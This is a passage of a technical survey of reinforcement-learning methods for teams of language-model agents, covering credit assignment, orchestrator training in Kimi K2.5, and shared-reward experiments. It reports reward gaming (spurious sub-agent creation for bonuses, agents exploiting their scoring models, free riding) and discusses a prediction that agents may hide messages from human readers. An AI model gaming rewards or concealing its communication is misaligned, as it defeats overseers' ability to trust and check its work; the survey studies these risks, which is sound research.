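With the pooled baseline, training makes most of what the checker wrote less likely, simply because the checker works on hard cases. Over enough samples, this constant shift of −0.6 would cancel out, but a group contains only a few runs, so it adds noise to each update.

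Dr. MAS gives each agent its own baseline, much as SPIRAL and MARSHAL do for each player in a game. If $R^i$ is the reward of run $i$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards attached to agent $k$'s messages, that agent's advantage is

$$A^{i,k} = \frac{R^i - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

An agent that writes three messages in a run counts that run's reward three times. Feng and colleagues show that pooling multiplies the average squared size of agent $k$'s gradient by roughly

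$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the pooled figures. In the example above this factor is (0.16 + 0.09)/0.25 = 1, so the updates are no larger than they would be with the checker's own baseline. But suppose the team succeeds 90 percent of the time overall and the checker still averages 0.2. The factor is then (0.16 + 0.49)/0.09, or about 7.2. Pooling is therefore most dangerous when a team almost always succeeds and one agent appears mainly in the failures. Using each agent's own mean and standard deviation brings the factor back to 1.

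With Dr. MAS, the checker learns nothing from a group if it appears in only one run, or only in runs that all fail, because its rewards don't vary. Dr. MAS also doesn't fix the first fault, because it compares an agent's messages even when they respond to different histories. AT-GRPO avoids both faults because each of its groups contains one agent's outputs to one prompt, but it has to rely on immediate scores, whereas Dr. MAS uses the final result of the whole run.

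### How much separate baselines help

Feng and colleagues tested Dr. MAS on two kinds of team. For mathematics, a solver wrote solutions and a verifier either approved them or asked for another attempt. For questions that need searching, a verifier decided whether the team had enough information, then called either a search agent or an answer agent. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks and seven question sets, with 16 attempts at each question:

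| Task and model | One agent, GRPO | Shared weights, GRPO | Shared weights, Dr. MAS | Separate weights, GRPO | Separate weights, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

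Dr. MAS did better than plain GRPO in all eight team comparisons. The reported overall gains of 5.6 percent on mathematics and 15.2 percent on search are relative, equal to about 3.2 and 5.3 points. The search gain depends heavily on one failed run of plain GRPO with separate 7B models. In that run, the norm (overall size) of the search agent's gradient rose above 80 and then became undefined, and the team learned not to search at all. Without that run, the average gain on search is about 1.8 points.

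The ablation also used separate 7B models, so it mainly measures what prevents this collapse. Giving each agent its own mean raised the score from 28.0 to 39.1, giving each its own standard deviation raised it to 42.9, and doing both raised it to 43.8.

Neither separate nor shared weights were consistently better. With Dr. MAS, separate weights did better in three of the four rows of results and shared weights in the other. Separate weights needed no extra hardware, because the system unloads idle models. Training three 7B models for search took about 26 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 25 hours for one shared model. Not every role needs a large model. A team with a 7B verifier and 3B models for searching and answering did almost as well as the all-7B team, and its estimated running cost was 41.8 percent lower.

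Feng and colleagues also compare their mathematics scores with AT-GRPO's. Dr. MAS scores higher on all three benchmarks the papers have in common when its agents share weights, and on two of the three when they have separate weights. This is weak evidence about the algorithms because the two papers' setups differ too much. For example, a single Qwen3-8B agent trained with GRPO scores 36.0 percent on AIME 2024 in one paper and 18.3 percent in the other.

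### One reward for joint work: MAGRPO

AT-GRPO's local rewards take effort to design because someone has to decide what good work means for each role. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Liang and colleagues avoid this with MAGRPO, which samples a group of joint runs, compares their team rewards, and uses the resulting advantages to train every agent. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) describes the advantages as centralized and execution as decentralized, so each agent acts on its own after training.

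Liu and colleagues applied MAGRPO to collaborative writing and coding tasks, and reported that training led to good responses and efficient cooperation. A shared reward suits such tasks because the quality of a jointly written text depends on how well its parts fit together. But it also rewards an agent that contributed nothing to a good result.

The team reward can also be hard to define. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, a follow-up from the same group, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that complete and accurate measures of quality are often unavailable, so they train teams on comparisons made by people or AI models instead. On writing, coding, tool use and travel planning, this performed nearly as well as training with fixed, well-defined rewards. Learning a reward model from the comparisons and then using reinforcement learning generally worked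 better than training on the comparisons directly, but the results depended on how well the data covered the task.

### Removing an agent

A more direct way to measure an agent's contribution is to ask what would have happened without it. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does this for every possible smaller team. If $v(S)$ is the reward that a set of agents $S$ would earn, and $N$ is the full team, agent $m$'s share is

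$$\phi_m = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{m\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{m\}) - v(S)\big)$$

An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the reward when the agents join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. Suppose two workers each find the same decisive document, and either one alone would earn a reward of 1. The first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

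Exact values quickly become too expensive. A team of ten agents has 1,024 possible subsets, and the trainer would have to estimate the reward of each one, for every task. SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), therefore uses a much simpler approximation. It masks one worker's part of a finished run, keeps everything else, and takes the difference in reward:

$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m})$$

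This needs only one extra evaluation per worker, but it can differ greatly from the Shapley value. In the example, removing either worker changes nothing, so both get zero credit for a document the team needed.

SHARP limits the damage by adding this credit to a reward for the team's final answer and another for valid tool calls. The planner, which divides the work, also gets a share of its workers' average positive credit. SHARP then normalises each agent's total separately, as Dr. MAS does. On four sets of research questions, SHARP averaged 32.6 percent with Qwen3-8B. MATPO, a similar planner-and-worker method that gives every agent the same reward, averaged 30.8 percent, and a single agent trained with GRPO averaged 27.9 percent. The lead over MATPO is small, and the reward for tool calls may account for some of it.

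*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* also removes an agent to measure its contribution, in a pair where one agent thinks and the other solves. The method often improved results, especially on MATH-500, but the gains varied between models and datasets.

### Replacing a message

Removing an agent forces its partners to work with a gap that they would never normally meet. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, argue that the result therefore measures the value of having the agent there rather than the value of what it wrote. This error doesn't change the ranking of different messages at the same point, but it distorts comparisons between agents, and extra samples don't reduce it.

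Their method, C3, replaces a single message instead. The trainer returns to the point just before the message, has the same agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the task from each one. If $\hat{Q}_j$ is the average final reward after alternative $j$, and each of the $n$ alternatives has the same number of continuations, its advantage is

$$A_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \hat{Q}_k$$

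For example, suppose a planner writes four alternative plans, and the team tries each one four times, succeeding three, two, two and one times. The average rewards are 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The first plan's advantage is its reward minus the average of the other three, 0.75 − 0.42 = 0.33, and the last plan's is −0.33. As in AT-GRPO, all the alternatives come from the same prompt, but here each one's score also reflects what the other agents then do with it, so a test that helped the coder find a bug would get credit for it.

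Re-running the team gives an unbiased estimate only if the trainer can restore everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, memory and decisions about who acts. This condition fails if, for example, a live website has changed since the first run. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, finds no consensus on which counterfactual method is right. It recommends treating estimates based on a model's prediction of what would have happened as proxies, unless researchers have checked them against re-runs.

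Chen and colleagues ran such a check on a two-agent team, in which one Qwen3-4B agent wrote a plan and the other a solution. As a reference, they ranked alternative messages using 16 continuations of each. C3's ranking from four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. The correlation for a value model trained on the same runs was only 0.29. A two-agent team trained with C3 scored 8.28 points higher on MATH-500 than one trained with MAGRPO, over five training seeds.

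C3 also used 37 percent fewer training tokens than MAPPO in that setting, because it regenerates only what comes after the message it replaces. However, the number of partial runs it needs grows with the number of messages. Sampling four alternatives with four continuations each at ten points in a run requires 160 partial runs per task, compared with the eight complete runs that Dr. MAS used for mathematics. If a fixed budget of eight continuations is spread over five messages, each message gets fewer than two alternatives on average, which is too few to compare.

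## Training large teams on one shared reward

Measuring each agent's contribution takes extra runs, and the number of runs grows with the number of agents and messages. This is hardly practical for a team of a hundred, so developers of large teams have tried simpler approaches. Moonshot AI trains only the agent that assigns the work. Others give every agent the same team score and let the agents learn during training how to divide the work. In both approaches, the agents largely decide how to organise a task, whereas most of the methods described so far fix the roles or the order of turns in advance.

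### Training only the orchestrator: Kimi K2.5

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 acts as an orchestrator, splitting a task into parts and creating sub-agents to work on them in parallel. According to Kimi's announcement, the model can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls per task. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* describes a task that uses all 100 sub-agents. The model was asked to find the top three YouTube channels in each of 100 subject areas. It learned to research the areas, create one sub-agent to search YouTube for each, and collect the findings in a spreadsheet.

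*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL), a training method that updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on frozen weights from an earlier stage of training, and the orchestrator receives their reports as it would any other tool output. This reduces the multi-agent problem to a single learner in a fixed environment. The Kimi Team froze the sub-agents because training everything together is unstable and because the final result is a poor measure of any one sub-agent's work, since a sub-agent may do bad work even when the final answer is correct, or good work when it is wrong. To save computation, training starts with small sub-agents and moves to larger ones later.

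The disadvantage is that the sub-agents never learn to work with this orchestrator, which can make the team perform much worse. In AT-GRPO's route-planning test, two agents trained separately scored 16 percent as a team, while two trained together scored 96 percent.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

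The first part rewards creating sub-agents, and the second rewards the share of assigned subtasks that they finish. The last part, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the result of the whole task. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training.

The first part is needed because a model that has rarely delegated is likely to be bad at it. Suppose the orchestrator solves 40 percent of tasks alone but only 35 percent when it delegates, because it divides the work clumsily. If only the result counted, training would make delegation rarer, and the model would never get enough practice to improve. The Kimi Team calls this serial collapse. A bonus of 0.1 for creating sub-agents would raise the average reward for delegating to 0.45, so the model would keep practising delegation.

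But the orchestrator can earn this bonus by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, which the Kimi Team calls spurious parallelism. A second bonus, for finished subtasks, reduces the incentive to do this. An orchestrator could presumably still collect both bonuses by assigning trivial subtasks, which is a good reason to phase the bonuses out.

PARL also limits how long a task may take, using a measure called critical steps. If the orchestrator takes $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps in stage $t$ and sub-agent $i$ takes $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$, the total is

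$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_t \Big( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Big)$$

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 40 steps. The stage counts as 41 critical steps, although the agents take 63 steps in total. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 20 steps would reduce the count to 21. Adding another sub-agent with a five-step job would not change the count. The measure therefore rewards an even division of the work, but it doesn't penalise unnecessary work that runs in parallel.

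The training tasks also favour delegation. They include wide searches, analysis of long documents and downloads of many files, all of which are hard for one agent to finish in sequence within the step limits. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. However, such tasks give the model little practice at recognising when it should do the work itself.

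On WideSearch, which tests collecting many pieces of information from the web, the swarm scored 79.0 and a single agent scored 72.7. On BrowseComp, which asks for hard-to-find facts, the swarm scored 78.4 and the single agent 60.6. But the single agent reached 74.9 when it could clear its context as it filled up, which reduces the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. Each sub-agent has its own context, so much of the benefit of delegating on BrowseComp may come from not running out of context.

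The gain in speed is larger, with the swarm up to 4.5 times faster on wide searches. These figures compare a swarm with a single agent, so we can't tell from them how much of the benefit came from training the orchestrator and how much from having sub-agents at all.

### Hiring a team: Avalon-M1

General Reasoning, an AI company, took a different approach in October 2026 with Reinforcement Learning from Collective Rewards, which gives a whole organisation of agents one collective advantage. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's model, Avalon-M1, and compares it with the paper's own method. Avalon-M1 has 120 billion parameters, with 12 billion active per token. One agent acts as chief executive. It designs the organisation, hires up to eight specialists, writes their roles, and can fire them. The agents message each other, work on shared files, and can read one another's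 full transcripts.

As in PARL, the reward encourages delegation. An organisation loses reward if it hires fewer agents than its budget allows. The trainer also adds up the rewards of all the agents. Jha and colleagues object that summing makes a team worth more simply because it is larger. If every member of a successful team earns 1, a team of four is worth 4 and a team of nine is worth 9, even if the extra five did nothing useful.

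It is hard to tell how much the collective reward helped. General Reasoning first fine-tuned the model on transcripts from another model, GLM-5.2, and didn't separate the effect of this from that of reinforcement learning. It also didn't train a single agent on the same tasks. A single agent that could think for as many tokens as the organisation used recovered about three fifths of the gain. Some of the rest could come from one agent reading everyone's transcripts and, in effect, doing the job alone. Jha and colleagues have a competing method to promote, but General Reasoning itself acknowledges the missing comparison and the three-fifths figure.

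### Four agents and four numbers

Jha and colleagues' method, also called s3, has no chief executive and no assigned roles. All the agents work at the same time, and each decides when to send and read messages. One of the paper's tasks is simple enough to follow in full. In *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs*, Burtenshaw and Rasul (2026) repeated it at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

Four copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, share one set of weights. Each copy receives a whole number from 1 to 99 and the names of its teammates. The team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in ascending order. If the numbers are 42, 7, 93 and 7, the correct answer is 7, 7, 42, 93, but no agent can give it until the other three have sent their numbers. The submitting agent must also include both sevens, because they belong to different agents, without counting a number twice when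 a teammate repeats a message.

In Jha and colleagues' version, every agent receives the reward

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25 \times \frac{\text{tokens the team wrote}}{\text{tokens the team was allowed}}\right)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful team that uses 40 percent of its allowance earns 0.9. A failed team earns 0 however little it writes, so it can't gain by giving up early.

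The trainer runs eight separate teams on the same four numbers and compares their rewards as GRPO does. Every token a team's members write receives that team's advantage. Later in training, all eight teams may succeed, so their rewards differ only because of length. If four teams earn 0.95 and the other four earn 0.85, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. A small difference in length then becomes a strong training signal, and the teams learn to write less.

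The Hugging Face run also penalized token use. Average success rose from 6.6 percent in the first five of 75 updates to 82.3 percent in the last five, according to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary of the experiment. Tokens per attempt fell by 37.4 percent, from about 13,000 to 8,000, while messages per attempt rose from 3.48 to 6.28.

Three messages are enough if three agents each send their number to the fourth. The teams averaged more than that from the start, but at first they rarely succeeded. Some teams may have sent too few messages, but others probably failed for different reasons, such as sending the wrong things, not reading what arrived or answering too soon. If a message to all teammates counts as one, the trained teams still sent about two more than they needed for everyone to share a number once. They might have improved further with more training. In Jha and colleagues'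 longer run of 200 updates, teams went through a phase of repeating their broadcasts before about 80 percent of them settled on one broadcast per agent.

Training also worked much better than giving the team extra attempts. The untrained team solved 37.5 percent of problems when given eight attempts at each, using about 103,000 tokens per problem. This is roughly what we'd expect from luck, since eight independent attempts with a 6.6 percent chance of success each would solve about 42 percent.

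The run is useful as a demonstration, but it is too small to establish much else. There was only one main training run, so we don't know how much the result would vary with the random seed. Most of the figures come from training problems. The final model solved 26 of 32 new problems, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 65 to 91 percent. A separate run with TRL, Hugging Face's training library, reached 60.9 percent on new problems after 50 updates, but it stopped earlier than the main run, so it can't resolve this uncertainty.

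The task also can't show whether a team is better than one agent, because no agent can succeed without the others' numbers. According to 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report, Hugging Face plans to cover that comparison in a later post. The agents in Jha and colleagues' version didn't have to invent a way to communicate either. Their prompt explained what to share and included an example broadcast, so training mostly taught a small model to follow the instructions reliably.

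### Why the reward has to be shared

Jha and colleagues compared the shared reward with two alternatives on the same task, with the same number of attempts. The team trained on the shared reward succeeded 93 percent of the time. A team whose agents each earned a reward only for submitting a correct list themselves succeeded 13 percent of the time. A team trained to imitate the successful teams, without reinforcement learning, succeeded 35 percent of the time. Imitation training copies everything a successful team does, including its redundant messages, and makes no use of failed attempts.

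Individual rewards create a social dilemma. An agent's own number is useful only to its teammates, and sending it uses a few tokens, so each agent does best to stay silent and wait for the others. During training, more and more agents read their messages before sending anything, and many eventually stopped sending their number. Each problem was a separate interaction with new names for the agents, so a silent agent never met the same teammates again and lost nothing by staying silent.

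A shared reward removes the dilemma because every agent gains when any teammate answers correctly. It also led teams to settle on having each agent broadcast once. In records from early in training, teams that did this succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that exchanged direct messages about the same problem, so the shared reward reinforced the single broadcast long before most teams used it.

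The paper's other task is a search that any agent could complete alone. Four agents explore separate copies of the same branching maze, which has 391 rooms and one exit. A complete search can take 780 moves, which is usually more than a single agent is allowed. Each junction lists its three doors in the same order for every agent, so agents that can't communicate tend to start with the same door. They succeed much less often when the exit is behind the third door. Trained agents that can send messages claim different branches and report dead ends, and they do about equally well wherever the exit is. Turning messages off lowered the team's success by 19 points.

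Individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones in the maze. Jha and colleagues say this is expected, because reports from teammates help an agent find the exit itself. That gives agents a reason to read reports but not to send them, since the first agent to reach the exit ends the game and takes the only reward, and a helpful report may make its sender lose. More likely, the agents had learned to send reports from the demonstrations they imitated before reinforcement learning, and 200 updates were too few to remove the habit. The number task had no such demonstrations. If so, a longer run with individual rewards might have led to silence in the maze too.

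Six evaluation seeds make the scores fairly precise, but Jha and colleagues trained each version only once. The gap between 93 and 13 percent is probably too big to be due to chance, though smaller differences might not reappear in another training run.

The teams kept some of their skill when they grew. With eight agents and eight numbers, the shared-reward team succeeded more than twenty times as often as the imitation-trained team, although neither had trained with more than four agents. With sixteen, every version did poorly. If each message has a probability $q$ of being sent, read and recorded correctly, an agent in a team of $N$ gets all the numbers with probability $q^{N-1}$. With $q = 0.95$, that probability is 86 percent for four agents and 46 percent for sixteen, so larger teams need more reliable agents.

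### What team transcripts cost

With a shared reward, the trainer doesn't have to measure each agent's contribution, but it gets less information per transcript. In the maze, Jha and colleagues used eight teams of four for each problem when training teams, and 32 separate attempts when training a single agent. Both methods generated 32 transcripts, but the teams produced eight scores while the single agent produced 32. With 100 trainable agents per team, eight teams would generate 800 transcripts and still produce only eight scores.

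Even for the number task, each update used 32 problems with eight teams on each, for a total of 256 teams and 1,024 agent transcripts. If each team's attempt took the 13,000 tokens that Hugging Face measured early in its run, one update would take about 3.3 million tokens. This is still cheap because the model is so small. Burtenshaw and Rasul put the cost of reproducing their example at about $50, for five hours on two H200 GPUs, while the Chinese report quotes Burtenshaw as saying about $20.

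Training a large model that makes hundreds of tool calls per task would take far more compute. Freezing the sub-agents, as Moonshot does, saves the compute used to update them but not the compute used to run them. Starting with small sub-agents reduces the compute used to run them, which probably matters more.

Messages also take up context that the agents could have used for the task. If every agent broadcasts once to the rest of its team, a team of four receives 12 messages in total and a team of sixteen receives 240.

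Agents also work at different speeds, so waiting for the slowest would leave hardware idle. Jha and colleagues let each agent write at most 1,024 tokens before the server can switch to another, and they deliver messages while other agents are still working. In the maze runs, new teams start before the latest update is finished, which speeds up generation but means that some transcripts come from a model up to four updates old. To compensate, the trainer ignores tokens whose probability has since changed by more than a factor of five.

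### Free riding, needless delegation and unreadable messages

Free riding under a shared reward should become harder to correct as teams grow. Suppose each agent in the maze would find the exit 30 percent of the time, independently of the others. One agent's success changes the team's result only if all the others fail, which happens 34 percent of the time in a team of four ($0.7^3$) and 0.5 percent of the time in a team of sixteen ($0.7^{15}$). In the larger team, the reward barely depends on whether any particular agent was working.

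The experiments don't show that this happens in practice. Early in training on the number task, about half of the teams included an agent that never sent its number, and the shared reward made this much rarer. The individual reward taught agents to withhold their work. But that task suits a shared reward unusually well, because the team can't succeed unless at least three of the four agents contribute. No one has tested the prediction at the scale where it matters most. Jha and colleagues trained teams of four, Avalon-M1's organisations have at most nine members, and Moonshot's 100 sub-agents don't learn. Free riding in large jointly trained teams therefore remains a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

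There is better evidence for needless delegation. The Kimi Team identified it as a way to exploit the bonus for creating sub-agents and added a second reward to prevent it, but didn't report how often it occurred. Avalon-M1's penalty for hiring too few agents creates a similar incentive, but it is unknown whether it led to useless hires. The s3 reward avoids this incentive by counting only the team's best result and penalizing token use. However, s3's agents never choose how many teammates to have, so they can't learn when a task needs fewer.

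It is also a conjecture that trained agents will develop messages people can't read. In *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems*, an essay for the investment firm Amplify Partners, Virani (2026) predicts that optimising communication between agents will lead them to hide messages in plain English. This is plausible because the reward in s3 depends on whether messages help the team and how many tokens they use, so a private shorthand that teammates understood would score better than a clear sentence. Also, when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a single model only for correct answers, its written solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. But the number task gives agents little to abbreviate or hide, and its most successful message is a plain broadcast of one number. A better test would use longer tasks and check whether people can still predict what an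 agent will do from the messages it receives.

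## What the methods share, and whether several agents beat one

A swarm of a hundred sub-agents has little in common with a coder and a tester, but nearly all of these methods train their agents in the same loop:

1. The trainer draws a task, such as a question, a programming problem or a deal of cards.
2. Each agent starts with a fresh context that contains its role and its part of the task.
3. The agents write messages or make moves until they reach an answer, finish the game or run out of turns.
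4. A program, a trained verifier or a judge scores the result.
5. The trainer turns the score into an advantage for each agent, turn or message.
6. An update such as PPO or GRPO changes the weights.
7. The trainer discards the transcript and draws another task.

There are small variations. AT-GRPO scores every message as the agents write it, and CURE's coder and tester exchange no messages at all. The larger differences are in who supplies the reward, who learns and how the trainer divides the credit:

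| Method | Aim | Source of reward | Weights | Division of credit | Turns per agent | Partners in training | Kept for the next task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPoRL | Cooperative | Trained verifier | Separate | Own score averaged with later scores | Two or three | Another learner | Weights |
| Debate (Kenton and colleagues) | Opposed | Model acting as judge | Shared | Judge's votes, split between solver and critic | One | Itself | Weights |
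| CURE | Mixed | Known unit tests | Shared | A different reward for each role | One | Itself | Weights |
| SPIRAL | Opposed | Rules of the game | Shared | Result minus the role's average | Until the game ends | Itself | Weights and role averages |
| MARSHAL | Both kinds of game | Rules of the game | Shared | Rewards from that turn onwards | Until the game ends | Itself | Weights |
| MMOA-RAG | Cooperative | Word overlap with a reference answer | Shared | One score for all, plus own penalties | One | Itself | Weights |
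| AT-GRPO | Cooperative | Programmed checks | Either | Comparison of four candidate messages | Up to four | Its own team | Weights |
| Dr. MAS | Cooperative | Check of the final answer | Either | Team result against the agent's own average | Varies | Its own team | Weights |
| Kimi K2.5 | Cooperative | Result of the task, plus early bonuses for delegating | Only the orchestrator learns | All to the orchestrator | Varies | Frozen sub-agents | Orchestrator's weights |
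| s3 | Cooperative | Check of the team's answer | Shared | One score for all | Varies | Copies of itself | Weights |

The last column of the table is nearly the same for every method, and no agent starts a task with any memory of its partners. SPIRAL also keeps a running average for each role, but only the trainer uses it.

### What a check can miss

The source of the reward affects how easily agents can cheat. Agents scored by the rules of a game have little to exploit, but the agents in MAPoRL and in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to exploit the models that scored them. Rewards computed by a program can also be wrong, because the program checks only what its designer thought to measure. For example, a word-overlap score can reward a wrong answer, and unit tests can miss a bug.

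Even a perfect check of the team's answer is a poor measure of each member's work. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of team with GRPO and gave every member the team's reward. In one team, three voters each answered a mathematics question and an aggregator chose the final answer. With 4-billion-parameter models, a quarter of the voters' wrong answers still earned the full reward, because the team's final answer was right.

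### Shared weights and separate ones

Sharing weights saves memory, but Zeng and colleagues found that teams with shared weights learned more slowly in nearly every matched pair of runs. This seems to be largely because GRPO averages the training signal over the tokens of each output. A token in a 40-token decision therefore has 75 times the weight of a token in a 3,000-token solution, so the short decisions dominated the shared update and the problem-solving roles learned slowly. When the researchers corrected for length in one voting team, it reached 90 percent of the common gain in 136 steps instead of 281. The team with separate weights needed 109 steps in a similar comparison.

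With separate weights, the accuracy of the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team fell from 50.9 percent at step 190 to 40.7 percent at step 300. The team's three voters shared one adapter, which took three update steps for each step the aggregator's adapter took. Merging those three steps into one delayed the decline. Some of the apparent difference between shared and separate weights therefore comes from how the trainer schedules updates and how much each one counts.

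A more basic problem with sharing weights is that the agents tend to make the same mistakes. The best evidence comes from *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), which trained separate models on mathematics questions without using the true answers. In the two-model version, each model answers a question 12 times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key for the other model. A response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise. GRPO updates both models, which never exchange messages.

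The natural comparison is TTRL, a method that uses a model's own most common answer as its key. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $p$, and treat all wrong answers as one alternative. In a simplified model of training, TTRL pushes $p$ towards 1 if it starts above one half and towards 0 if it starts below. In Co-RL the direction depends on the other model. Yang and colleagues prove that two models with starting probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ both learn the right answer if

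$$p_A + p_B > 1$$

and both learn the wrong one if the sum is less than 1. If model A starts at 0.9 and model B at 0.2, the sum is 1.1, so A corrects B. With TTRL, B would have learned the wrong answer. But if A starts at 0.7, the sum is 0.9 and both learn the wrong answer, although A would have learned the right one by itself. Different mistakes therefore help only if the model that is right tends to be more consistent than the model that is wrong.

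In practice the effect was positive but modest. The strongest version pairs a Qwen model with a Llama model and gives one of them rephrased questions. The average scores on seven benchmarks in mathematics, code and science were:

| Model | Untrained | Own answers as key (TTRL) | Other model's answers as key (Co-RL) | True answers as key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
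| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL improved the models by 3.0 to 7.9 points, but TTRL achieved most of the same gain, trailing Co-RL by about 2 points on average. It is hard to see why training on an unreliable answer key would beat training on the true answers, and the table has no error bars, so those small leads may be noise.

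The results fit the explanation about mistakes. By the end of training, two separately trained models from the same family agreed on 79.8 percent of questions, models from different families agreed on 68.4 percent, and models from different families that were also given differently worded questions agreed on 60.4 percent. Accuracy rose as agreement fell. Even the same-family pairs did better than TTRL on average, so separate weights helped without any other source of diversity.

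Co-RL was also more stable. In the run with the two larger models, TTRL's accuracy eventually collapsed, leaving it about 22 points behind Co-RL on MATH-500. Because Co-RL trains two models, Yang and colleagues also trained both models with TTRL and compared the pairs, using a vote over eight answers for each pair. The Co-RL pairs still led by 2.0 to 3.1 points. They didn't compare the Co-RL pairs with pairs trained on true answers, so this test shows the value of a different model's feedback only when there is no answer key.

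### When dividing a task saves data

Specialised agents might also learn from less data, because each has less to learn. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* analyses this in terms of sample complexity, the number of examples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward with high probability. The analysis cuts a response into $K$ segments and gives each to a separate agent. Agent $i$ has $d_i$ trainable parameters, and a single agent that writes the whole response has $d$. Leaving out logarithmic terms, the upper bounds on the number of examples grow as

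$$N_{\text{single}} \sim \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{independent}} \sim \frac{\max_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{dependent}} \sim \frac{K^2 \sum_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The segments are independent if the reward for each depends only on that segment, and dependent if it also depends on earlier ones. When they are dependent, errors can spread from one agent to the next, so the bound requires a precision of $\varepsilon/K$, which is where the $K^2$ comes from.

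For example, suppose a report with four sections is written either by one agent with 40 million trainable parameters or by four agents with 10 million each. The team's bound is a quarter of the single agent's if the sections are unrelated, but 16 times as large if each section builds on the earlier ones. In the second case, matching the single agent's bound would limit the four agents to 2.5 million parameters in total. Giving every agent an adapter as large as the single agent's, which is closer to common practice, would make the team's bound 64 times the single agent's.

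A designer could score related sections separately anyway and accept some error. Let $\alpha$ be the largest possible gap between the average of the separate scores and the true score. The bound then has $(\varepsilon - 2\alpha)^2$ in place of $\varepsilon^2$, so the four-agent team keeps its advantage only if

$$\frac{1}{4} \le \left(1 - \frac{2\alpha}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

again leaving out logarithmic terms. This requires $\alpha$ to be at most $\varepsilon/4$. For a target of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the separate scores could never be wrong by more than 0.025, and at 0.05 the guarantee disappears altogether.

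These are upper bounds, so a larger one doesn't prove that a team needs more data. They also assume that each agent has its own parameters, which rules out weight sharing. Still, the paper's small experiments, which used GSM8K and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, agree with the predictions. Teams needed fewer examples than a single agent when the task joined several unrelated questions, but more when they had to split one question into thinking and solving. Agents with unrelated questions have no reason to communicate, so the theory predicts the clearest advantage for teams on the tasks that least need teamwork. It also assumes that the team and the single agent write the same kind of response, so it leaves out what a team might gain by checking its work and trying again.

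### Trained teams against one trained agent

Zeng and colleagues tested this more directly, with 36 training runs on mathematics and code using Qwen3 models of three sizes. They compared three arrangements. In the retry team, an evaluator can send a generator's answer back, for up to three attempts in mathematics. The voting team has three voters and an aggregator. In the planning team, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write solutions and a synthesizer gives the final answer. The table has the accuracy on 1,412 mathematics problems, with tokens written per problem in brackets. The teams have separate weights for each role:

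| After training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 31.4 (3.5k) | 49.9 (3.3k) | 66.6 (2.9k) |
| One agent, higher length limit | 34.6 (3.9k) | 56.4 (4.1k) | 76.3 (3.6k) |
| One agent, vote over three answers | 36.9 (10.5k) | 57.8 (10.0k) | 74.0 (8.8k) |
| Retry team | 39.5 (14.1k) | 57.6 (7.5k) | 75.2 (7.6k) |
| Voting team | 28.5 (13.0k) | 50.9 (10.0k) | 68.1 (8.1k) |
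| Planning team | 36.0 (15.0k) | 55.5 (12.4k) | 67.9 (9.2k) |

Training improved every team, but it also improved the single agent. Voting over three answers from the single agent worked much better than training a voting team, while using a similar number of tokens. Only the retry team did better than the single agent's vote, and it did so at two of the three sizes.

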